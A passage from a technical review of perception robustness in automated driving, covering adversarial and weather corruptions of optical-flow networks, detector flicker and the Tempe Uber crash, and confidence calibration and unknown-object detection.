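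The attacker had to compute these perturbations separately for each pair of frames. A single pattern for all pairs, under the same size limit, left the predictions mostly unchanged. In segmentation, by contrast, Metzen and colleagues found one pattern that made a network predict the same false street scene for nearly every image, although they allowed changes about twice as large.

The universal patterns did more damage in dark, uniform areas such as shadows, where the image has little texture to match. Elsewhere, the scene's own texture probably outweighs the added pattern, which would explain the difference.

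Schrodi and colleagues go too far in concluding that flow networks are robust as long as attackers cannot access the image stream. Their search for a universal pattern used only five gradient steps at a time, so it may have missed a harmful one. The printed patch also disturbed FlowNetC, even though the attacker had no access to the image stream.

More accurate optical-flow networks may be easier to attack by altering the whole image. Oei and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Schmalfuss and colleagues that found a strong trade-off between accuracy and robustness to such attacks. They suggest that accurate networks have to use fine image detail, which these attacks alter.

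Adversarial training helps protect optical-flow networks, but it makes them less accurate on unattacked images, by an amount that depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on attacked KITTI images. When they limited the perturbations to 0.002, the network's error on unattacked images rose from 5.47 to 5.96 pixels. With a limit of 0.02, it nearly doubled, to 10.15 pixels. Training against the smaller perturbations gave no significant protection against the larger ones, so protecting the network against larger perturbations meant accepting the larger error.

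### Flashing infrared lights

Both the correlation layer and the older brightness equation work best when an object looks the same in consecutive frames. You et al. attacked this assumption with infrared lights that change from one frame to the next. People cannot see infrared, but many cameras without an infrared filter record it.

The researchers mounted nine 840-nanometre lights on a plastic plate and moved it along a small indoor track. A camera 30 to 120 centimetres away recorded 30 frames per second. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, searched for light intensities that disrupted the flow. The search took too long for a moving target, so the researchers used its results to train a small network that could set new intensities between frames.

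You et al. tested the attack on RAFT and PWC-Net and scored the output from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the network had detected no motion. In one comparison, RAFT's output scored 0.919 under attack and 0.820 without it. The unattacked score was already high, presumably because most of the image was a still background, so the attack raised it by only about 0.1. They did not report end-point errors.

The attack weakened as the plate moved faster. At the highest speed, 33 centimetres per second, RAFT's score under attack was 0.838, close to the unattacked score in the other comparison. At that speed the plate moved about 1 centimetre per frame, whereas a car at 50 km/h covers about 46 centimetres in the same time.

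The researchers had in mind people evading surveillance, such as a driver trying to avoid a traffic camera. Their results show that changing lights can interfere with flow estimates in a laboratory, but are weak evidence of a danger to a car's own perception.

### Rain, snow and noise

Bad weather can disrupt optical-flow estimation without an attacker, and it adds moving objects to the scene. RobustSpring, a benchmark by Oei and colleagues, applies 20 corruptions to 2,000 frames from Spring, a computer-animated film. The researchers adapted the corruptions to video where this made sense. For example, snowflakes and raindrops follow paths through a three-dimensional scene instead of appearing at random in each frame.

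The benchmark compares a network's prediction $f(I)$ for the original images with its prediction $f(I^c)$ for the corrupted ones:

$$R^c=\mathrm{EPE}\big[f(I),f(I^c)\big]$$

The table shows the average change in the predicted flow, in pixels, for four of the corruptions. This change is the numerator of the Lipschitz ratio. Oei and colleagues left out the denominator, the change in the images, because they had already tuned the corruptions to change the images by similar amounts. The second column gives the ordinary error on the original images.

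| Network | Error without corruption | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.49 | 16.73 | 8.54 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.70 | 8.60 | 3.60 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 0.33 | 5.70 | 19.99 | 4.69 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 6.56 | 11.13 | 7.92 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 0.36 | 2.81 | 33.00 | 5.30 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 2.72 | 2.22 | 18.20 | 12.08 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 0.92 | 7.43 | 42.41 | 7.16 |
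| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 63.71 | 39.79 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 1.04 | 2.79 | 40.18 | 39.73 |

Changes in brightness had little effect on most of the nine networks, but rain and snow changed the predicted motion by far more than the networks' normal errors. The best choice depends on the conditions, since FlowNet2 was the most stable network under Gaussian noise and the least stable in rain. SEA-RAFT had the lowest average over all 20 corruptions, but it may have had an advantage from fine-tuning on Spring. Oei and colleagues say that none of the networks had been fine-tuned on Spring, yet their list of trained models gives a Spring version for SEA-RAFT.

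A change in the prediction can be correct. Raindrops move, so a network that correctly reported their motion would get a worse score. To check how much this mattered, Oei and colleagues recalculated the scores without the pixels that rain had altered, about 90 per cent of the image, and the scores changed by at most 5 per cent. Most of the instability therefore came from false motion that had spread to the background, which could mislead software looking for moving road users.

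Oei and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has a more basic limitation. A network that predicted zero motion for every scene would receive a perfect score, because its output would never change. They therefore publish the results beside Spring's accuracy ranking.

### Corruptions on real driving scenes

KITTI-FC, a benchmark by Yi and colleagues, uses real driving images with known motion, although its corruptions are still artificial. It has 80 pairs of test images, 20 types of corruption and five levels of severity. Yi and colleagues tested 33 variants of 17 flow methods. Besides the change in the prediction, they measured the loss of accuracy relative to the true flow $u$:

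$$R^d=\mathrm{EPE}\big[f(I^c),u\big]-\mathrm{EPE}\big[f(I),u\big]$$

This measure uses the true motion, but a constant output would still score zero because its error would be the same with and without the corruption. A developer therefore also needs the total error. For example, Gaussian noise increased the error of DIS, an older method without a neural network, by only 0.8 pixels, compared with 9.5 for RAFT. But DIS already had an error of 20.6 pixels on the original images, compared with RAFT's 4.3, so RAFT was still more accurate on the noisy images.

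How much a corruption visibly changes an image is a poor predictor of how much it harms the network's output. Spatter, which imitates droplets on the lens, changed RAFT's predictions by 18.6 pixels on average, while fog changed them by only 3.1, even though fog altered the images' pixel values much more. Droplets hide the small details that the network needs for matching, whereas fog lowers the contrast but leaves many edges in place.

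Yi and colleagues fine-tuned each supervised network on 120 uncorrupted pairs of KITTI driving images, which made some networks much worse in snow. The table gives the resulting errors in pixels. Each snow figure is the error on clean images plus the reported loss of accuracy.

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Snow, before | Snow, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 3.8 | 1.7 | 15.9 | 44.2 |
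| GMA | 4.2 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 51.7 |
| RAFT | 4.3 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 35.8 |
| DPFlow | 3.8 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.6 |

DPFlow improved in both conditions, so fine-tuning does not always cause this problem. Fine-tuning also reduced SEA-RAFT's error in synthetic frost. But a developer who tested SEA-RAFT only in clear weather would have seen its error fall by more than half and missed the large increase in snow.

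The size of that increase may not apply to real snow. KITTI-FC generates snowflakes separately for each frame, so a flake in the first image has no true counterpart in the second, whereas a real flake can remain visible in both. RobustSpring models this continuity, but on animated scenes. Oei and colleagues found that a network's relative stability under synthetic noise mostly matched its results on the noisiest real KITTI images, but they did not make the same comparison for rain or snow.

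### Standard benchmarks and real video

Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, tested networks on 8,204 pairs of real video frames without added corruptions. Most of the pairs came from two existing datasets, and the researchers made the other 1,000 in four categories: large displacements, hidden objects, repeated textures and changes in lighting. The videos cover many subjects besides driving.

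For fairness, the comparison used versions of each network that its developers had trained only on two standard synthetic datasets, FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. A prediction counted as wrong if it missed the true position by at least 3 pixels and by at least 5 per cent of the motion.

Across all the networks, lower errors on KITTI, Spring and Sintel (another animated film) generally went with lower errors on real video. But among networks that beat RAFT on these benchmarks, further benchmark gains brought no improvement on real video, and sometimes the results got worse. A carmaker choosing between two recent networks could therefore learn little from their benchmark scores.

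Benchmark scores can miss errors caused by changes in lighting. GMA and a small version of SEA-RAFT had similar results on KITTI, but when only the lighting changed in a stationary scene, GMA correctly predicted almost no motion, while SEA-RAFT predicted motion where there was none. In a car, such an error could make a parked vehicle appear to move when a shadow crosses it.

Among the strongest networks, those that did well on large displacements and repeated textures tended to do worse on lighting changes and hidden objects. Reijalt and colleagues suggest that tuning a network for large motions can make it less reliable when there is little motion. A car needs to handle both, since it may wait at a junction and then drive through it seconds later.

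Nothing moves in the 250 new pairs with lighting changes, so the true motion is zero at every pixel. The other 750 pairs have only five hand-marked points each. People chose easily recognised points, such as edges and bright spots, so these pairs are less useful for testing networks on plain surfaces like asphalt, where matching is difficult. The markings are fairly reliable. When other people marked 100 of the points again, their positions differed by an average of 0.58 pixels. In a separate check on another dataset, two different sets of five points gave almost identical rankings of the networks.

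More synthetic training data did not reliably close the gap. Some recent networks were also trained on TartanAir, which has more than a million synthetic frame pairs, but the best results on the new pairs came from networks trained on only the two standard datasets or on those plus a small amount of more realistic data. The networks differed in design, so this comparison cannot show how extra data would affect any one of them.

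## Predictions that change from frame to frame

A detector can find a pedestrian in one video frame and miss the same person in the next, although the scene has barely changed. Most segmentation networks and object detectors process each frame separately. Their standard training loss never compares two frames, so it does not penalise predictions that change between them.

### Why the output flickers

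Consecutive frames always differ slightly because of sensor noise, motion blur or changing light. These differences can have the same effect as an adversarial perturbation: an object's score dips below the confidence threshold, and the detector briefly misses the object even though it is still visible. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls such a miss "detector flicker". Similarly, a pixel in a segmentation map can switch class when two classes are nearly tied.

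A shift of a single pixel can also change the result, because networks repeatedly halve the resolution of their internal maps. For example, if a layer keeps every second value in a row, a bright line one pixel wide survives at a position the layer keeps but vanishes if it moves one pixel to the side. Real layers usually combine neighbouring values before discarding any, which weakens the effect but does not generally remove it. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to give the same internal map in a new position, and a distant pedestrian may be less than 32 pixels wide.

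Non-maximum suppression can also alternate between two overlapping boxes with nearly equal scores, keeping one in one frame and the other in the next. If the boxes' centres are 20 centimetres apart on the road and the camera records ten frames per second, a simple estimate would give someone standing still a speed of 2 metres per second. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar case in which the box around a stationary vehicle shook and the software forecast that the vehicle would merge into traffic.

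### Measuring stability

The simplest measures count changes between frames. For traffic signs, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the label stays the same. One wrong label in the middle of ten frames causes two changes in nine pairs, so the consistency is 7/9, or 0.78. For lane markings, *Recursive Video Lane Detection* (2023) separates flickering, where the network finds a lane in only one of two adjacent frames, from missing, where it finds the lane in neither. A network that never finds the lane has no flickering, so measuring flickering alone would not reveal the failure.

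Boxes can also shift or change size. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) already measured both interrupted trajectories and jitter around the true position. The Stability Index by Wang, Meng and colleagues extends the idea to three-dimensional boxes. It compares the detector's output for one object in two consecutive frames, after removing the object's real movement:

$$SI = SI_c\times\frac{SI_l+SI_e+SI_h}{3}$$

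The terms in the fraction measure the stability of the box's location, extent and heading, and $SI_c$ measures the stability of the confidence score. Each lies between 0 and 1. If the confidence score is highly unstable, the index is low even if the box is steady.

They tested eleven detectors on Waymo driving data. On a scale of 0 to 100, the index ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 for vehicles but only from 62.0 to 74.7 for pedestrians. Ten of the detectors used only lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The results therefore show that flicker also occurs in lidar detectors, but they do not measure it in a camera network.

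Accuracy and stability appear to be correlated in the results of Wang, Meng and colleagues, although they conclude that there is no evident correlation. Across the eleven detectors, the correlation works out at about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians. A developer still has to measure stability separately, because there are exceptions. For example, TransFusion, the only detector that also used camera images, was the most accurate for vehicles but seventh in stability.

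For segmentation, Varghese, Roß and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, use mean temporal consistency. They move each pixel of the previous prediction $\hat y_{t-1}$ along the estimated optical flow, which gives an expected map $\tilde y_t$, and compare this with the new prediction:

$$\mathrm{mTC}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}\mathrm{mIoU}(\hat y_t,\tilde y_t)$$

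Four networks that process single frames scored between 75.7 and 82.1 per cent on Cityscapes video. A large version of SegFormer had an mIoU almost eight points higher than a small version, but its temporal consistency was only 0.3 points higher.

This measure needs no labels, which is useful because Cityscapes has fine labels for only one frame in each 30-frame sequence. But a network that labels a pedestrian as road in every frame counts as perfectly consistent. Errors in the flow estimate also affect the result. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021) tested this with sequences that alternated predicted and correct maps, so the true consistency was known. A flow-based measure followed the true value less closely than one that matched similar-looking pixels. *Time2General* (2026) avoids rewarding consistent errors by counting only pixels that the network labels correctly throughout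 a window of several frames, but this requires labels.

### Which pedestrians the detector loses

Like mIoU and mAP, these measures ignore how relevant each pedestrian is to the car. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) selects dangerous misses by time to collision, the time left before the car and pedestrian would collide. Some dangerous misses remained even after a tracker processed the detections. Two networks of similar accuracy also differed considerably in how many critical scenes they produced.

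A later study, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024), applied the approach to 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse driving video. In 17 of them, the detector missed the pedestrian completely or placed the box badly at a critical moment. In one track, it first found the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before the possible collision and lost them again at about 2.25 seconds. The study used a fairly weak detector to provide a variety of failures, so these counts are not typical of a production car.

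The 2024 study also proposes a check for such losses. The check fits a straight line to the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box over recent frames. A sudden departure from the line, for example when something partly hides the pedestrian, lowers the credibility score. When less than two seconds remained before a possible collision, one threshold flagged at least 94 per cent of misses and at most 2 per cent of correct detections.

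For those figures, the researchers took the position of each missed pedestrian from the labels, which a car would not have. When they extrapolated the position from earlier detections instead, the check flagged about 97 per cent of the misses it had flagged with labels. This second test included only real misses, so it did not measure how often the check raises a false alarm when a pedestrian has walked out of view. The extrapolation also needs at least two earlier detections, so the check cannot flag a pedestrian the detector has never found.

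### Waiting for three detections in a row

Trackers often wait for several detections before they report a new object, so that one false box does not make the car brake. Suppose a tracker needs three in a row, and the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames. The expected number of frames until the third consecutive detection is

$$E=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^2}+\frac{1}{p^3}$$

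The expected wait is 3.7 frames when *p* is 0.9 and 9.1 frames when *p* is 0.6, because at 0.6 most attempts fail before the third detection and the count starts again. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car covers about 5 metres during the shorter wait and 13 metres during the longer one.

Real misses are rarely independent, since their causes, such as a low sun or a parked car in front of the pedestrian, usually last for many frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 90 per cent of frames overall but has an 80 per cent chance of missing again after each miss, misses come in runs of five frames on average. The average wait hardly changes, at 3.8 frames, because detections also cluster. But the chance that the tracker is still waiting after ten frames, or about 14 metres, rises from 0.5 to 3.6 per cent. If the detector has just missed the pedestrian, the average further wait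 is 7.3 frames, about twice as long as with independent misses.

The effect on established tracks is much greater. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame has an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, the chance that all 14 frames in a given series are misses is one in 100 trillion. With the clustered misses described above, it is about one in 180. A safety argument that multiplies the error rates of single frames can therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

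In a simulation from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The system kept detecting her until the crash but changed her class repeatedly and never classified her as a pedestrian.

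| Seconds before impact | Class, with the sensor credited | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
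| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. An object newly classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. The pedestrian was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software discarded the evidence of that movement each time it changed the classification.

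The crash is not evidence about a camera network, because the NTSB's timeline attributes every classification to radar or lidar. The system also used camera data to classify objects, but the timeline does not show what the cameras contributed or which algorithm caused the classifications to change.

Unstable classification was also only part of the cause. The software was designed to discard the history and to assign no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Even when the class stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, so a steady but wrong class might not have saved her.

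Other decisions removed the remaining protection. When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It was also designed not to brake at maximum force if that would only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and the human operator was looking down until about a second before the crash. At the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 28 metres to stop, plus the distance covered while the brakes built up force. It had easily enough room to stop at first detection, but not 1.2 seconds before impact.

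Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that it would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

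### Using earlier frames

One remedy is to give the network more than one frame. Varghese and colleagues changed the attention layers of existing segmentation networks to also use stored features from the two previous frames, with weights of 0.8 and 0.64 relative to the current frame. The table shows the results on BDD100K, in per cent.

| Network | mIoU, single frame | mIoU, three frames | Consistency, single frame | Consistency, three frames |
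|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, small | 51.4 | 51.6 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| SegFormer, large | 59.8 | 61.6 | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| UMixFormer, small | 54.3 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 |
| UMixFormer, large | 61.9 | 62.9 | 86.5 | 89.6 |

The small SegFormer became much more consistent but hardly more accurate, so much of the gain in consistency may have come from repeating the same errors from frame to frame. On Cityscapes, consistency rose by only 0.5 to 2.6 points. The method needed 18 to 23 per cent more computation and lowered the frame rate by 15 to 17 per cent. Using more than two earlier frames did not improve the results further and sometimes made them slightly worse, because moving objects are no longer where the older features place them.

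Training can also improve consistency without slowing the network in the car. Wang, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a lidar detector with an extra loss that penalises differences between its errors on two views of the same object. When the views came from frames up to 16 apart, the stability index for pedestrians rose from 68.4 to 73.1, but accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8. Using two altered copies of the same frame achieved most of the stability gain, with an index of 71.9, and accuracy rose slightly to 70.2.

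Trackers smooth the output after detection. Many use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its estimated motion and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. *Albireo* uses the predicted box to fill short gaps between detections. Each frame without a detection increases the uncertainty, and after a fixed number of misses the system removes the object. This would keep a briefly hidden pedestrian in the output, but it would also prolong false detections, as the sign memory in production cars does. If the pedestrian stops or turns during the gap, the predicted box keeps moving in the old direction.

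Smoothing the confidence scores involves a similar compromise. Suppose the software adds 80 per cent of the previous smoothed score to 20 per cent of the new score and reports an object when the result is above 0.50. If an object with a smoothed score of 0.90 scores zero in one frame, the software still reports it, because its smoothed score falls only to 0.72. But if a new pedestrian scores 0.90 from the first frame, the software does not report them until the fourth. Between those two frames, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a ten-frame-per-second camera moves more than 4 metres. When a pedestrian with a smoothed score of 0.90 leaves, the software continues to report them for two more frames. Stronger smoothing would keep objects in the output through longer gaps in detection but lengthen both delays.

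Wang, Meng and colleagues point out that a good tracker also hides the detector's instability from anyone who measures only the tracker's output. A developer who does this may not notice that the detector is losing pedestrians for longer and longer periods until a gap is too long for the tracker to bridge.

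## Confidence scores that do not match correctness

Trackers and planners use a detector's confidence scores to decide which detections to act on. If boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct only 75% of the time, every threshold and smoothing rule that uses the score relies on an overestimate. The problem is worst for types of objects that were not in the training data, because the network's output has no value that means "unknown".

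### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Softmax values always sum to one, so a network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes has to divide all of the probability at a pixel among those classes, even if the pixel shows something outside them, such as a sofa that fell off a lorry. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading a softmax value as the probability that a prediction is correct.

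Softmax also discards information that might reveal the sofa, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 12, 7 and 6 give the first of three classes a value of 0.99, and so do raw scores of 2, −3 and −4, even though the lower scores may mean that the pixel resembles none of the classes.

Many object detectors compute a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class. An unknown object can score low for every class, so the detector leaves it out. This avoids a false label, but the planner receives no sign that anything is there.

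### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network built from ReLU layers becomes arbitrarily confident if an input is far enough away. They take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, the softmax value of some class approaches 1:

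$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k\ \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}}=1$$

A ReLU network is piecewise linear and has a finite number of pieces. As $\alpha$ grows, the input eventually enters a piece that extends to infinity and stays there. In that piece each raw score is a straight line, $z_k=\alpha s_k+a_k$, so the lead of the class with the largest slope $s_k$ grows linearly with $\alpha$. For two classes with slopes that differ by 0.5 and equal constants $a_k$, the higher softmax value is 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$.

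The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear function (apart from the constant) in the outer pieces. Trained networks almost always meet this condition. The theorem covers networks with convolutions, pooling and residual connections, but not transformers, because attention layers are not piecewise linear.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the input can grow without limit. Camera values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not predict the output for an image of a sofa on the road, whose pixel values are ordinary. The theorem is more useful for identifying inadequate fixes. For example, dividing all raw scores by a constant only delays the rise in confidence.

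Hein and colleagues instead changed the training by adding noise images and penalising any confident prediction on them, including on the variation of each image that gave the most confident prediction an attack could find. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs and left accuracy about the same, but they tested it only on small images such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

### Measuring the gap

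A network is calibrated if its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}_j-\mathrm{acc}_j\big|$$

Suppose one bin holds 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.9, and 75 per cent are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If the only other bin holds 3,000 detections with a confidence of 0.6, and 58 per cent are correct, its gap is 0.02. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each bin, is then about 0.05.

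Changing the score in the first bin from 0.9 to 0.75 would close its gap. But if 500 of those detections come from daytime images and are 95 per cent correct, and the other 500 come from night images and are 55 per cent correct, the new score is 0.20 too low by day and 0.20 too high at night, even though the ECE for the bin is zero.

In segmentation, the ECE can hide large errors on rare classes. If pedestrians fill one pixel in a thousand and the network's confidence on them is 0.4 too high, they add at most 0.0004 to the ECE. *DA-Cal* (2026), which studies calibration across different driving datasets, gives all classes equal weight for this reason. Uncertainty also concentrates at the borders of objects, where a pixel could belong to either side. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods that judge each pixel separately produce many false alarms when they search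 for unknown objects.

An object detector assigns no confidence score to an object it misses. If a test set contains 200 pedestrians and a detector reports 100 boxes at a confidence of 0.9, 90 of which are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated but has missed 110 pedestrians. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the area outside their boxes, which is where the planner routes the car. Many optical-flow networks output no confidence for any pixel.

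*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that a detector's calibration error also depended strongly on where in the image an object was. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), the class scores of Faster R-CNN were too low before post-processing, which filters the detections, and too high after it.

### Measures made for detectors

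The simplest version of ECE for detectors replaces accuracy with precision, so a box that barely overlaps a pedestrian enough to count as correct is treated the same as one that fits exactly. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) instead compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80 per cent of the boxes in a bin are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, the confidence should be 0.60.

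Oksuz and colleagues also showed that calibration error is easy to lower without changing the detector. They added one-pixel boxes with a confidence of zero. These boxes match no object, so they count as perfectly calibrated, and the calibration error fell while average precision did not change. Oksuz and colleagues therefore count only boxes above the confidence threshold that the detector would use in operation.

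*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a calibration measure, LaECE₀, that removes the cut-off between correct and incorrect boxes. With a cut-off at an IoU of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.48 should have a confidence of zero, which amounts to reporting no object. Under LaECE₀, its confidence should be 0.48.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number $T$ before softmax. Developers choose $T$ using labelled images held out from training. With two classes and a raw-score difference of 5, the confidence is 0.993, and a $T$ of 2 lowers it to 0.924. The method adds almost no computation in the car. It never changes which class ranks first, so it cannot correct a wrong label.

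For detectors, Kuzucu and colleagues recommend two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling adds a shift as well as a scale. Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases, so a box with a higher original score never ends up below one with a lower score. The table shows how isotonic regression affected Deformable DETR on Cityscapes. All figures are in per cent, and lower is better.

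| Test images | LaECE₀, before | LaECE₀, after | Average error per box, before | Average error per box, after | Detection error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.3 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 69.5 |
| Mixed corruptions | 21.4 | 16.4 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 80.5 |

The error per box is the difference between a box's confidence and its actual IoU. Recalibration barely changed this error, even on clean images, where LaECE₀ fell by more than half. The corrected scores are right on average, but a single score is still a poor estimate of its box's IoU. The measure in the last column combines missed objects, false boxes and poor placement, and recalibration did nothing to stop it rising in bad conditions.

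Across 14 detectors tested on everyday photographs, isotonic regression reduced localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE₀) from 10.6–34.4 per cent to 6.7–8.9 per cent. The best calibrated detector, Co-DETR, still missed 22.7 per cent of the objects at its operating threshold.

How well a correction to confidence scores works depends on the images used to fit it. One detector tested on COCO had a precision-based calibration error of 12.8 per cent without correction. Isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images reduced the error to 1.3 per cent, but fitting it on a different dataset raised the error to 14.2 per cent.

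Part of the advantage that earlier work found for methods with special loss functions to improve calibration during training came from comparing them with a badly trained baseline. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained the standard detector and one such method, Cal-DETR, on Cityscapes for longer and with larger images, the standard detector had the lower calibration error, 2.9 per cent against 4.0.

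### Noisy data and limited knowledge

A network's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, as with motion blur on a distant figure. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images would not remove it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the network has learned too little about what the image shows, such as an unfamiliar animal. Suitable training images could reduce this epistemic uncertainty.

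Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, separate the two with entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

$$\underbrace{H[Y\mid x,D]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{I[Y;\theta\mid x,D]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[Y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $\theta$ stands for network weights that are consistent with it. If two networks both give a pixel 0.5 for "person" and 0.5 for "road", the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives "person" a value of 1 and the other gives "road" a value of 1, the average and the total are unchanged, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. A single network's softmax output cannot distinguish these cases.

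An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. Developers compare the networks' outputs to see where they disagree, or average them. Five networks need about five times the training, memory and computing time of one. Dropout sampling approximates an ensemble with one network. It randomly sets some internal values to zero, repeats the prediction perhaps 20 times and measures how much the results vary. This saves memory, but each repetition has to recompute every layer after the first random change.

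Neither method offers a guarantee, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. The entropy calculation is meant to give two separate estimates, but in practice they are strongly correlated. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), ensembles improved segmentation but did not reliably correct its calibration, whether on clean images or under noise, blur and fog.

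Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes, rather than one class, and guarantees that the set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. In the simplest version, developers compute $1-p$ for each of 999 labelled examples, where $p$ is the softmax value of the correct class, and take the 900th smallest result as a limit $q$. For a new input, the set contains every class with $1-p\le q$. A pixel might get the set "person or rider". The extra computing time is negligible, and the guarantee holds however poor the network is, although a poor network produces large sets.

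The guarantee requires the new input and the labelled examples to come from the same conditions, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A guarantee based on examples from dry summer days therefore does not extend to snow. Pixels from one image also resemble each other, so a million pixels from ten images provide far less evidence than a million independent pixels would. The 90 per cent is an average over all inputs, and the figure for pedestrians could be much lower unless developers choose a separate limit for each class. If an object belongs to none of the listed classes, no set can contain the right answer.

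### Finding unknown objects on the road

Ordinary confidence does not reliably indicate whether an object is unfamiliar, so researchers have built methods that give every pixel a separate score for being unknown. Shoeb and colleagues compared published results on two sets of road images with obstacles outside the Cityscapes classes. The first, SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow. The second, a version of LostAndFound, has 1,043, taken in conditions like those of Cityscapes.

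Average precision (AP) measures how well the score separates unknown pixels from normal ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal pixels that the method flags as unknown when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of unknown pixels. All figures are in per cent.

| Method | Trained with examples of unknown objects | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, false alarms | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, false alarms |
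|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1 | 0.1 | 79.3 | 22.6 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4 | 0.1 | 81.0 | 1.5 |
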